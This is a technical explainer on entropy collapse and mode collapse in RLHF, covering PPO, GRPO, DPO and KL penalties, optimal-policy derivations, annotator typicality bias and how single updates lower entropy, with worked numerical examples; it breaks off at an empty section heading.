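# Entropy collapse and mode collapse in RLHF: causes, measurement and detection across training rounds

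## What RLHF trains, and what it means for a policy to collapse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers higher.

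RLHF makes assistants more useful but tends to make their output less varied. The model's choice of each next token (a word or fragment of a word) can become nearly certain, which researchers call entropy collapse. Its complete answers can also converge on a few kinds, which they call mode collapse. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated page on the essayist Gwern's website that discusses models up to Claude 3, describes some symptoms users noticed, such as poems that drift into rhyme unasked. "Model collapse" is a different phenomenon, in which models degrade because developers train them on the output of earlier models.

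*DAPO* (2025), a technical report from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, describes entropy collapse while training Qwen2.5-32B, an open pretrained model, on competition mathematics. The team sampled 16 answers per problem and rewarded the correct ones. Under a standard algorithm, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from near zero to 30%. In these early runs, the entropy of its token choices fell quickly, and for some problems the sampled answers became "nearly identical". The reward alone would not have revealed this. A revised method later reached 50%, so the first run had ended well short of what the model could learn, though only part of the revision dealt with entropy. The reward came from a program that checked final answers rather than from a model of human preference, so these results may not hold for RLHF.

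### The pipeline

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token over a large body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a distribution over possible actions, so the language model being trained is the policy.

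Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the remaining stages in a form that later work largely kept. They worked at OpenAI with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and the task was to summarise Reddit posts. They first trained the pretrained model on summaries that people had written, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. They then collected about 64,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries and trained a reward model on them. The reward model is a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new output layer that returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. If annotators preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, its loss is

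$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 2 points between two scores therefore amounts to a prediction that annotators will choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. In the last stage PPO trained the policy, starting from the supervised model, to write summaries with high scores.

These steps can repeat in rounds. In each round, annotators compare answers from the current policy, the team retrains the reward model on all the comparisons so far, and PPO runs again. Stiennon and colleagues did not follow this cycle strictly, and revised their procedure as labels came in. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied the same sequence to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

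### What PPO optimises

PPO works in batches. The current policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm then takes several small steps that change the probabilities of the tokens in those answers. The direction of the change for each token depends on its advantage: how much better the answer scored than one would have expected at that position. A value model $V$ supplies the expectation, since it predicts the final score from the prompt and the text so far. The usual estimate of the advantage is

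$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=R_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before token $t$, $R_t$ is the reward at that step, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are discounts between 0 and 1. Each $\delta$ is the value model's prediction error over one token. If both discounts equal 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward still to come minus $V(s_t)$. For example, if the value model predicted 0.4 and the answer earned 1.0, the advantage is 0.6.

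The clipped objective turns advantages into updates. Write $\rho_t$ for the probability of token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

PPO raises the probability of tokens that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse, with no further gain once a probability has changed by more than a set ratio. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a common default, if a token has a positive advantage and a probability of 0.10, any increase beyond 0.12 adds nothing to the objective in that update. If the advantage is negative, the gain stops once the probability falls to 0.08. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, points out that, because the objective takes a minimum,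 clipping ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective. If a token's probability has moved the wrong way, the full correction still applies.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, stresses that clipping limits the incentive to change the policy but does not bound the probability ratio or the divergence between the old and new policies. All tokens share the same network weights, so a PPO update for one token can push another token's ratio outside the clipping range. Small excesses can also add up over thousands of updates, because each new batch resets the policy used for comparison.

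A separate term ties the policy to a fixed point. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the supervised fine-tuned model, and RLHF subtracts a penalty for departing from it:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,k(x,y),\qquad k(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to answer $y$ given the prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the reference model assigns to it.

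The penalty is called the KL penalty because its average over the policy's own answers is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model. The penalty on an answer grows as the policy makes that answer more likely relative to the reference model. With $\beta=0.05$, an answer that is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.23 points of reward.

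Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including this term. It should keep the policy's answers close to those the reward model had learned to judge, and it should act as an entropy bonus for the policy, "deterring it from collapsing to a single mode". But when Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) repeated the summarisation task with PPO and LLaMA 7B in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, the answers to a given prompt became less varied as they raised $\beta$.

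### GRPO, RLVR and DPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a variant of PPO without a value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each advantage from the group's own rewards:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other four get −1. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all 16 get the same reward, which is common when the answers are nearly identical, every advantage is zero and the prompt's rewards contribute nothing to the update.

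Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. RLVR often uses GRPO and often omits the KL penalty. *DAPO* describes the penalty as unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. A run that collapses without the penalty therefore lacked a constraint that RLHF normally applies.

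Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses human comparisons but needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, restate the derivation. The best policy under a KL penalty has a known form, so one can express the reward through the policy itself, as $\beta\,k(x,y)$, where $k$ is the same logarithm as in the KL penalty, plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, which leaves the loss

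$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,k(x,y_w)-k(x,y_l)\,]\big).$$

DPO thus raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. For next-token probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

in units called nats if the logarithm is the natural one. Take a position where three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.80 nats. If training sharpens the probabilities to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it falls to 0.11 nats. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of choices, which drops from 2.2 to 1.1: the policy has gone from a real choice to almost none, although the most likely token is the same as before.

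Policy entropy is the average of this quantity over all positions in the policy's own sampled answers (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*). Some papers use the same name for the entropy of the distribution over complete answers, which equals the expected sum of the token entropies along an answer. The two have different scales, and answer length directly affects the sum, so readers comparing published values need to check which one each paper reports.

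### Four failures that need separate names

Entropy collapse is a fall in policy entropy so fast or so deep that the policy stops sampling alternatives while it could still improve. Hao and colleagues describe two kinds of damage in RLVR. The policy stops finding new solutions, and in GRPO the advantages no longer separate good answers from bad.

Mode collapse occurs when a policy's complete answers concentrate on a few kinds, although other answers are equally good. This can happen because the objective rewards a high expected score but does not reward variety itself. In per-input mode collapse, repeated answers to the same prompt become similar in content. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of document-retrieving models, not RLHF, treats answers that say essentially the same thing as collapsed even if their wording differs.

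Token entropy can miss this entirely. Suppose two models respond to the request "Name a shade of blue". One picks evenly among eight one-word answers, each a different shade. The other picks evenly among eight sentences that all name navy. Over complete answers, both have an entropy of 2.08 nats (the natural logarithm of 8), but only the second has collapsed. The request comes from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which describes a training method that rewards good answers for differing from one another. A hundred replies from the original model, Qwen3-8B, contained about 18 distinct shades, and a hundred from the retrained model contained 40.

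A policy can also have low entropy and still produce varied outputs. For example, a model might write 200-token stories by choosing evenly among eight plots at the first token and then continuing each plot in one fixed way. Its policy entropy would be about 0.01 nats per token, which looks like collapse on a chart, but sixteen samples would still contain about seven different plots.

Some prompts need no diversity. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives the example of Einstein's birthday, where sixteen identical correct replies lose nothing. Sixteen identical wrong replies to a hard mathematics problem can be a case of entropy collapse without mode collapse, because the policy has stopped sampling a better answer but hasn't lost any that were only as good as the one it repeats.

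Across-input mode collapse occurs when answers to different prompts grow more alike. Kirk and colleagues separated it from the per-input kind by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, then measuring variety within each set of 16 and across a collection with one answer from each prompt. In short summaries, RLHF sharply reduced variety within prompts on two of three measures and slightly reduced it across prompts, compared with supervised fine-tuning. The third measure, which tracks whether answers contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. An initial check on instruction-following models found no clear effect, possibly because the measures suit short texts better than long ones.

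A policy can lose one of these forms of variety and keep the other. A summariser that always returns the same accurate summary of a given post has no per-input diversity, though its summaries of different posts differ as they should. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found the opposite pattern in agents that they trained by reinforcement learning on planning, web navigation and similar tasks. The agents' reasoning stayed varied for any one input but stopped depending on the input, a condition they call template collapse. They explain it with an identity from information theory:

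$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).$$

The total entropy of the reasoning $Z$ is its mutual information with the input $X$, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, plus $H(Z\mid X)$, the entropy that remains once the input is known. If two equally common prompts share the same eight equally likely reasoning templates, $H(Z\mid X)$ is 2.08 nats and the mutual information is zero. If each prompt has its own eight equally likely templates, $H(Z\mid X)$ is still 2.08 nats, but the mutual information is 0.69 nats. Entropy logs estimate only $H(Z\mid X)$, which is the same in both cases.

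Reward overoptimisation occurs when the reward-model score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Stiennon and colleagues produced it deliberately by training policies against an early reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Samples from a heavily optimised policy also showed across-input collapse. A summary about taking up gymnastics and another about a colleague who watches Netflix at work both contain the odd phrase "stubbornly postponees".

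Overoptimisation can occur without a fall in entropy. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, on the same summarisation task with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the entropy term rose in the overoptimised runs and fell in the stable ones. They ran each configuration only once, and the bonus rewarded entropy directly, so the result is a counterexample but gives little evidence of how often overoptimisation occurs without a fall in entropy under an ordinary KL penalty. Diversity can also fall without overoptimisation. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiments, GPT-4 rated the RLHF policy above the supervised model on both Reddit posts and unfamiliar news articles, even though the RLHF policy's summaries of any one post had become much more alike.

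## Why maximising reward favours a few answers

RLHF can reduce variety even when the reward model is accurate and training works perfectly, because the distribution that maximises the objective often puts most of its probability on a few answers. To see why, we can assume that training can reach any distribution over complete answers, with no sampling noise and no limits on what the network can represent.

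### The best possible policy

Without a KL penalty, the objective for a given prompt is the average reward, $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$. Moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one always raises this average, so the optimal policy produces only top-scoring answers. If one answer scores 3.0 and another 2.9, the optimal policy assigns the second no probability. If several answers tie for the top score, any split between them is optimal. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that this includes putting all the probability on one of them.

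With the KL penalty, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big].$$

The policy that maximises it has a known form. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

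$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. The constant cancels when two answers are compared:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The odds between two answers grow exponentially with the gap in their rewards, so a modest gap can produce extreme odds. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a gap of 1 with $\beta=0.1$ gives odds of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. A gap of 0.1 with $\beta=0.05$ gives odds of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4 to 1. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so values of $\beta$ are comparable only between runs whose rewards are on the same scale.

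*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, since every answer the reference model can produce keeps some probability. The theorem is correct, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. At odds of 22,000 to 1, the weaker answer would appear in roughly one out of 1,400 sets of 16 answers.

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their odds stay the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer, A, 50% of the time, another correct answer, B, 5% of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 45%. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum is 91% A and 9% B. A is still ten times as likely as B, and would be for any value of $\beta$, so the penalty does not even out the probabilities of equally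 good answers. If we treat the wrong answers as a single outcome, entropy falls from 0.86 to 0.30 nats because the optimal model almost never gives them.

### Target and direction

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) builds on this formula to dispute the common explanation that reverse KL divergence causes mode collapse. KL divergence is not symmetric, so it has two forms. The usual RLHF penalty is the reverse form, an average over the policy's answers. The forward form averages $\log(\pi_0/\pi)$ over the reference model's answers. Some researchers blame the reverse form for the loss of variety because it has a reputation for being "mode seeking", while the forward form has a reputation for being "mass covering".

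Reverse KL has this reputation because of cases where the distribution being fitted is too simple. When a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it across both. A language model can represent many peaks at once, so both divergences have the same minimum, an exact match with the target. If the target is narrow, a perfectly trained policy is narrow too, whichever divergence training minimises. According to a calculation in the paper's 2025 version, with a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta=0.001$, described there as a common value, the better of two otherwise equal answers ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely.

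Switching the penalty itself to forward KL has a different effect, because it changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the new optimum as

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds, so this switch doesn't rebalance them either. For unequal rewards, however, the direction matters more than the authors' emphasis suggests. With a gap of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the forward formula gives odds of about 20 to 1, against 22,000 to 1 for the reverse one. With a gap of 0.1 and $\beta=0.001$, it gives about 200 to 1 instead of $10^{43}$. The same $\beta$ does not impose an equally strong constraint in both forms, so these pairs are not a like-for-like contest, but the forward penalty does leave weaker answers far more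 probability. That gives some support to Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who argue that work on RLVR has neglected alternatives to reverse KL.

When the better of two answers is rarer under the reference model, the trained policy's preference between them depends on $\beta$. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, an answer with reward 0.75 was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model as an answer with reward 1.0. The formula predicts that the two should be equally likely at $\beta=0.132$, and that the better answer should be more likely below that value. The trained policies did switch preference between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$. Both answers have substantial probability only when $\beta$ is near the crossover.

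The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real runs can miss it. One sign of this is Kirk and colleagues' finding that a higher $\beta$ made summaries less varied. GX-Chen and colleagues found another when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured, but some settled on 2. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original odds of each number, so it cannot explain either the collapse to one number or the runs that settled on 2, and the training process itself must have contributed.

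### How training separates equally good answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer one explanation. They reduce the problem to a single choice among outcomes, such as the final answers to a question. Each outcome has an adjustable score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. If training follows the gradient of the average reward in very small steps, with no KL penalty, then

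$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where the advantage $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, since the policy samples common outcomes more often and they contribute more to the gradient. Of two equally good outcomes, the one that starts ahead therefore pulls further ahead.

In the earlier example, the correct answers A and B both start with an advantage of 0.45, but A's is multiplied by 0.5 and B's by 0.05. In a numerical solution of the equation, the odds of A over B rise from 10:1 to about 80:1 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%. At the KL-regularised optimum, the odds would still be 10:1.

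Sinha and colleagues' equation does not support their claim that the odds grow exponentially. As bad outcomes disappear, the average reward approaches the reward of the good ones, so the advantages shrink towards zero and the drift slows. With two outcomes, with rewards of 1 and 0, the odds eventually grow only in proportion to training time. If every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero and there is no drift.

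They also attribute the collapse to the objective itself, whatever the optimisation algorithm, but the average reward is the same for any split between A and B. The extra factor $p_i$ appears because training adjusts the scores by plain gradient ascent. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a different update, which finds the distribution with the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the current policy. This update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. The feedback loop therefore comes from combining expected reward with a particular kind of update. It matters in practice because language models are trained by gradient steps, although their outcomes share network weights and do not have separate scores as in the simplified model.

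Sinha and colleagues also tested GRPO on a small grid with several equally rewarded regions. Even with an entropy bonus, the policy put most of its probability on one region. This confirms that the effect can occur in a controlled setting, but this grid task is very different from RLHF on open-ended prompts.

Sampling noise can also push apart the probabilities of equally good answers. Huang and colleagues study a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with every sample rewarded equally. On average, a small update leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, yet expected entropy falls. Suppose a policy splits evenly between two answers, and a noisy update moves it to 60–40 in one direction or the other with equal chance. The average is still 50–50, but entropy has dropped from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in either case. The next samples come from the shifted policy, so training has no tendency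 to return it to 50–50. Their proof requires entropy to be concave along each update, which need not hold everywhere in a large network. This noise could explain why some of the runs that were free to output 1 or 2 settled on the number the original model produced less often.

### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

In RLVR, ties are common because every correct answer typically gets the same reward. A learned reward model returns a continuous score, so two answers rarely tie, and the exponential applies to the difference between their scores.

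Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out the consequence for disagreement among annotators. Suppose a share $p$ of them prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. The usual reward-model loss is lowest when $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))=p$, so the reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Inserting this gap into the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')}\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

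Training raises the annotators' odds to the power $1/\beta$. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, which means a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model finds both answers equally likely, the policy gives the majority's choice this often:

| Annotators who prefer it | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 69% | 83% | 99.97% |
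| 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The policy would match the annotators' split only at $\beta=1$.

Small majorities can also arise by chance. If annotators have no real preference between two synonyms and the reward gap is estimated from 100 comparisons, a 55–45 split would not be unusual. At $\beta=0.1$, that split would give one synonym 88% of the probability. A real reward model pools evidence across many prompts, which should reduce such errors, but the same exponential amplifies any that remain.

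Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. That needs qualifying, since the optimum without a penalty is narrower still. Their point becomes clearer when the penalty is split into two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_0(y).$$

The first part rewards entropy, and the second rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. A single coefficient, $\beta$, controls both, so a developer who raises it to get more variety also strengthens the pull towards the reference model. Teams that want large improvements in reward choose a small $\beta$. Modified objectives can control the two parts separately.

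In a small test with a learned reward model, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts and compared its answers to creative questions before and after training. GRPO lowered a measure of semantic diversity from 0.220 to 0.193, with standard errors of 0.009. The number of functionally distinct answers barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, and the diversity of word sequences rose. The loss of semantic diversity is much milder than the near-certainty in the table, perhaps because training stopped well short of the optimum.

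### Preference data that favours typical text

The reward itself may favour common answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that annotators tend to prefer text to which a pretrained model assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. More data would not remove it, because a reward model that predicted the annotators perfectly would reproduce their bias.

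Such a bias breaks the ties that would otherwise preserve the reference odds. Suppose the reward equals true quality $q(y)$ plus a small bonus for familiarity, $\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$, treating the reference model as the measure of what is familiar. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{q(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

With $\alpha=\beta=0.1$, the exponent on the reference probability is 2. If the reference model favours one of two equally good answers by 10 to 1, the trained policy favours it by 100 to 1. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.05 raises the odds to 1,000 to 1. A bias too weak to notice in any single comparison can therefore strongly concentrate the policy on a few answers.

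Some of the preference for likely text may be justified. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of models that grade writing, notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or fluency, so the measured preference may combine bias with real judgements of quality. Replacing annotators with a model does not remove the preference. According to earlier work that the study cites, model judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

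### When users want the best answer every time

Someone who asks a question once sees one answer and doesn't benefit from the others the policy might have produced. Developers want the policy to concentrate on few answers when a question has one correct answer, or wherever they need reliable behaviour. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes narrowing as the intended effect of post-training, which is meant to make undesirable responses rare.

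Amplifying a majority also helps when disagreement comes from mistakes. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. If 80% of annotators correctly pick the better answer, a policy that chose answers in the same proportions would give the worse one 20% of the time.

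Concentrating on a few answers is a problem when the value lies in the set of answers rather than in any single one. The simplest case is a request for a random choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that more than 94% of calls returned the same option on prompts where every option should be equally likely. The paper attributes this to instruction post-training, which covers more than RLHF.

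Developers face a similar problem when they use models to generate training data or simulate a population. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 10,000 random character descriptions, and more than 10% of the characters were called Astrid. Each description may be good on its own, so accuracy and win rates, which score answers one at a time, do not detect the repetition.

Variety also helps with hard problems, because a user or a program can try several answers and keep one that works. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which 60% of preferred solutions use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. At $\beta=0.1$, with a reference model that finds both methods equally likely, the optimal policy uses synthetic methods 98% of the time. The probability that ten attempts all use the wrong method is then about 84%, compared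 with 0.6% under the original 60–40 split.

In creative work, what is best for one user may not be best for users as a group. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar. On contested political or moral questions, a policy that always gives the view of a 55% majority omits the views of the other 45%.

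A narrow default matters less if users can easily override it, as when a model that suggests recipes with meat switches after someone says they are vegan. Dierking and colleagues tested whether this ability survives training. They trained models to favour one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism over collectivism, and then asked them to answer from the other side. In their RLHF runs on Llama-3.1, they calculated the expected reward and the KL term exactly over the available options, which removed sampling noise. The trained side came to dominate on neutral prompts, and the models became worse at adopting the opposing view on request. After the same number of training steps, models trained with a weaker KL penalty had lost more of this ability. Across the study's experiments, models that failed to adopt the opposing view could mostly no longer identify which answer expressed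 it. The preference labels were deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows what strong pressure can do but doesn't measure how much ability ordinary RLHF removes.

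## How each PPO update lowers entropy

Policy entropy can fall sharply early in training, long before the policy nears its optimum. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) reports this drop in many RLVR runs with no measures to prevent it, and explains it by deriving how a single update changes the next-token probabilities. The derivation doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so it also applies to RLHF, but researchers have tested it almost entirely in RLVR, mostly on mathematics problems.

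### Entropy change as a covariance

At each position, the network gives every token $k$ in its vocabulary a score $z_k$, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose an update raises one logit by a small amount $\delta$ and leaves the others alone. That token gains about $p_k(1-p_k)\delta$ of probability, and all the other tokens shrink by the same proportion. Putting these changes into the formula for entropy gives a change of $-p_k(\log p_k+H)\,\delta$. If the update moves every logit, the effects add up:

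$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_k p_k(\log p_k+H)\,\Delta z_k=-\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_k,\ \Delta z_k).$$

The average of $\log p_k$ under the policy is $-H$, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability is above or below average, which makes the sum a covariance. Entropy falls if the update raises the logits of likely tokens more than those of unlikely ones, and rises if it does the opposite.

The reward determines the logit changes. If choosing token $k$ earns $r_k$, the average reward is $\sum_k p_k r_k$, and its gradient with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k A_k$, where the advantage $A_k$ is $r_k$ minus the average. A step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the logit by $\eta\,p_k A_k$, and

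$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_k,\ p_k A_k).$$

This formula relies on several approximations. It leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and terms in the square of the step size. It treats the logits in each context as free to move separately, although all contexts share the same network weights. It assumes plain gradient ascent, whereas most teams use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight according to past gradients. It also describes a single fixed context, while policy entropy is an average over a mix of contexts that shifts as the policy changes.

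Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, remove the assumption of separate logits. They take two gradients with respect to the network's weights, one towards higher reward and one towards higher entropy. To first order, the entropy change is the step size times the dot product of these gradients, so entropy falls when they conflict, making the dot product negative. This analysis still includes only the update computed from the context whose entropy is being measured, and ignores the effects of updates from other contexts.

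### One update worked through

The earlier position has three possible tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.80 nats. The table shows the result of one exact gradient step of size 1 when one token earns a reward of 1 and the other two earn nothing.

| Rewarded token | Advantages | Logit changes | New probabilities | New entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | 0.21, −0.14, −0.07 | 0.76, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.70 |
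| 0.2 | −0.2, 0.8, −0.2 | −0.14, 0.16, −0.02 | 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | −0.07, −0.02, 0.09 | 0.68, 0.20, 0.11 | 0.83 |

When the most likely token is rewarded, the covariance formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.099, and it actually falls by 0.102. When the least likely token is rewarded, the predicted and actual rises are both 0.032. The approximation is good even for a step this large, at least when each logit can move independently.

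*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that raising a single token's logit lowers the entropy $H$ if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises it if the probability is below. This threshold is one divided by the effective number of choices, $e^{H}$. Here it is 1/2.2, or 0.45, and only the first token exceeds it.

Hao and colleagues extend this to negative advantages, which reverse each effect:

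| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Rare token | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to reduce entropy. The outcome depends on which of the four kinds of update outweighs the rest.

### Why likely tokens gain most

In the worked example, rewarding the likeliest token lowers entropy about three times as much as rewarding the rarest one raises it. The difference comes from the factor $p_k$ in the gradient, which reflects how often PPO samples each token. PPO samples the likeliest token seven times as often as the rarest.

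A capable pretrained model already gives good continuations a higher probability than bad ones, so advantage and log-probability are positively correlated from the start. Petrenko and colleagues point out that this correlation lowers entropy even in algorithms that use each batch for a single update. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which fits the steady decline in entropy they observed.

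At most positions in an answer, the policy gives one token most of the probability. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as it trained on grade-school mathematics. The share of positions where a single token had a probability of at least 0.9 rose from 78% before training to 92% after 360 steps. So when an answer earns a positive advantage, most of its tokens are ones the policy was already nearly certain to choose.

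But such tokens have little entropy left to lose. Hao and colleagues found that over the first 50 steps of training, entropy changed most at positions where it was high. The policy has a real choice between continuations at these positions, so a run of entropy-lowering updates does the most damage there.

In RLHF, the KL penalty counteracts this fall in entropy by reducing the advantage of tokens that have become more likely than they were under the reference model. The effect is small at first. With $\beta=0.05$, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.03 points for a token whose probability has grown from 0.5 to 0.9, and a 1-point difference in reward between answers would easily outweigh that.

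### Predicted and measured entropy

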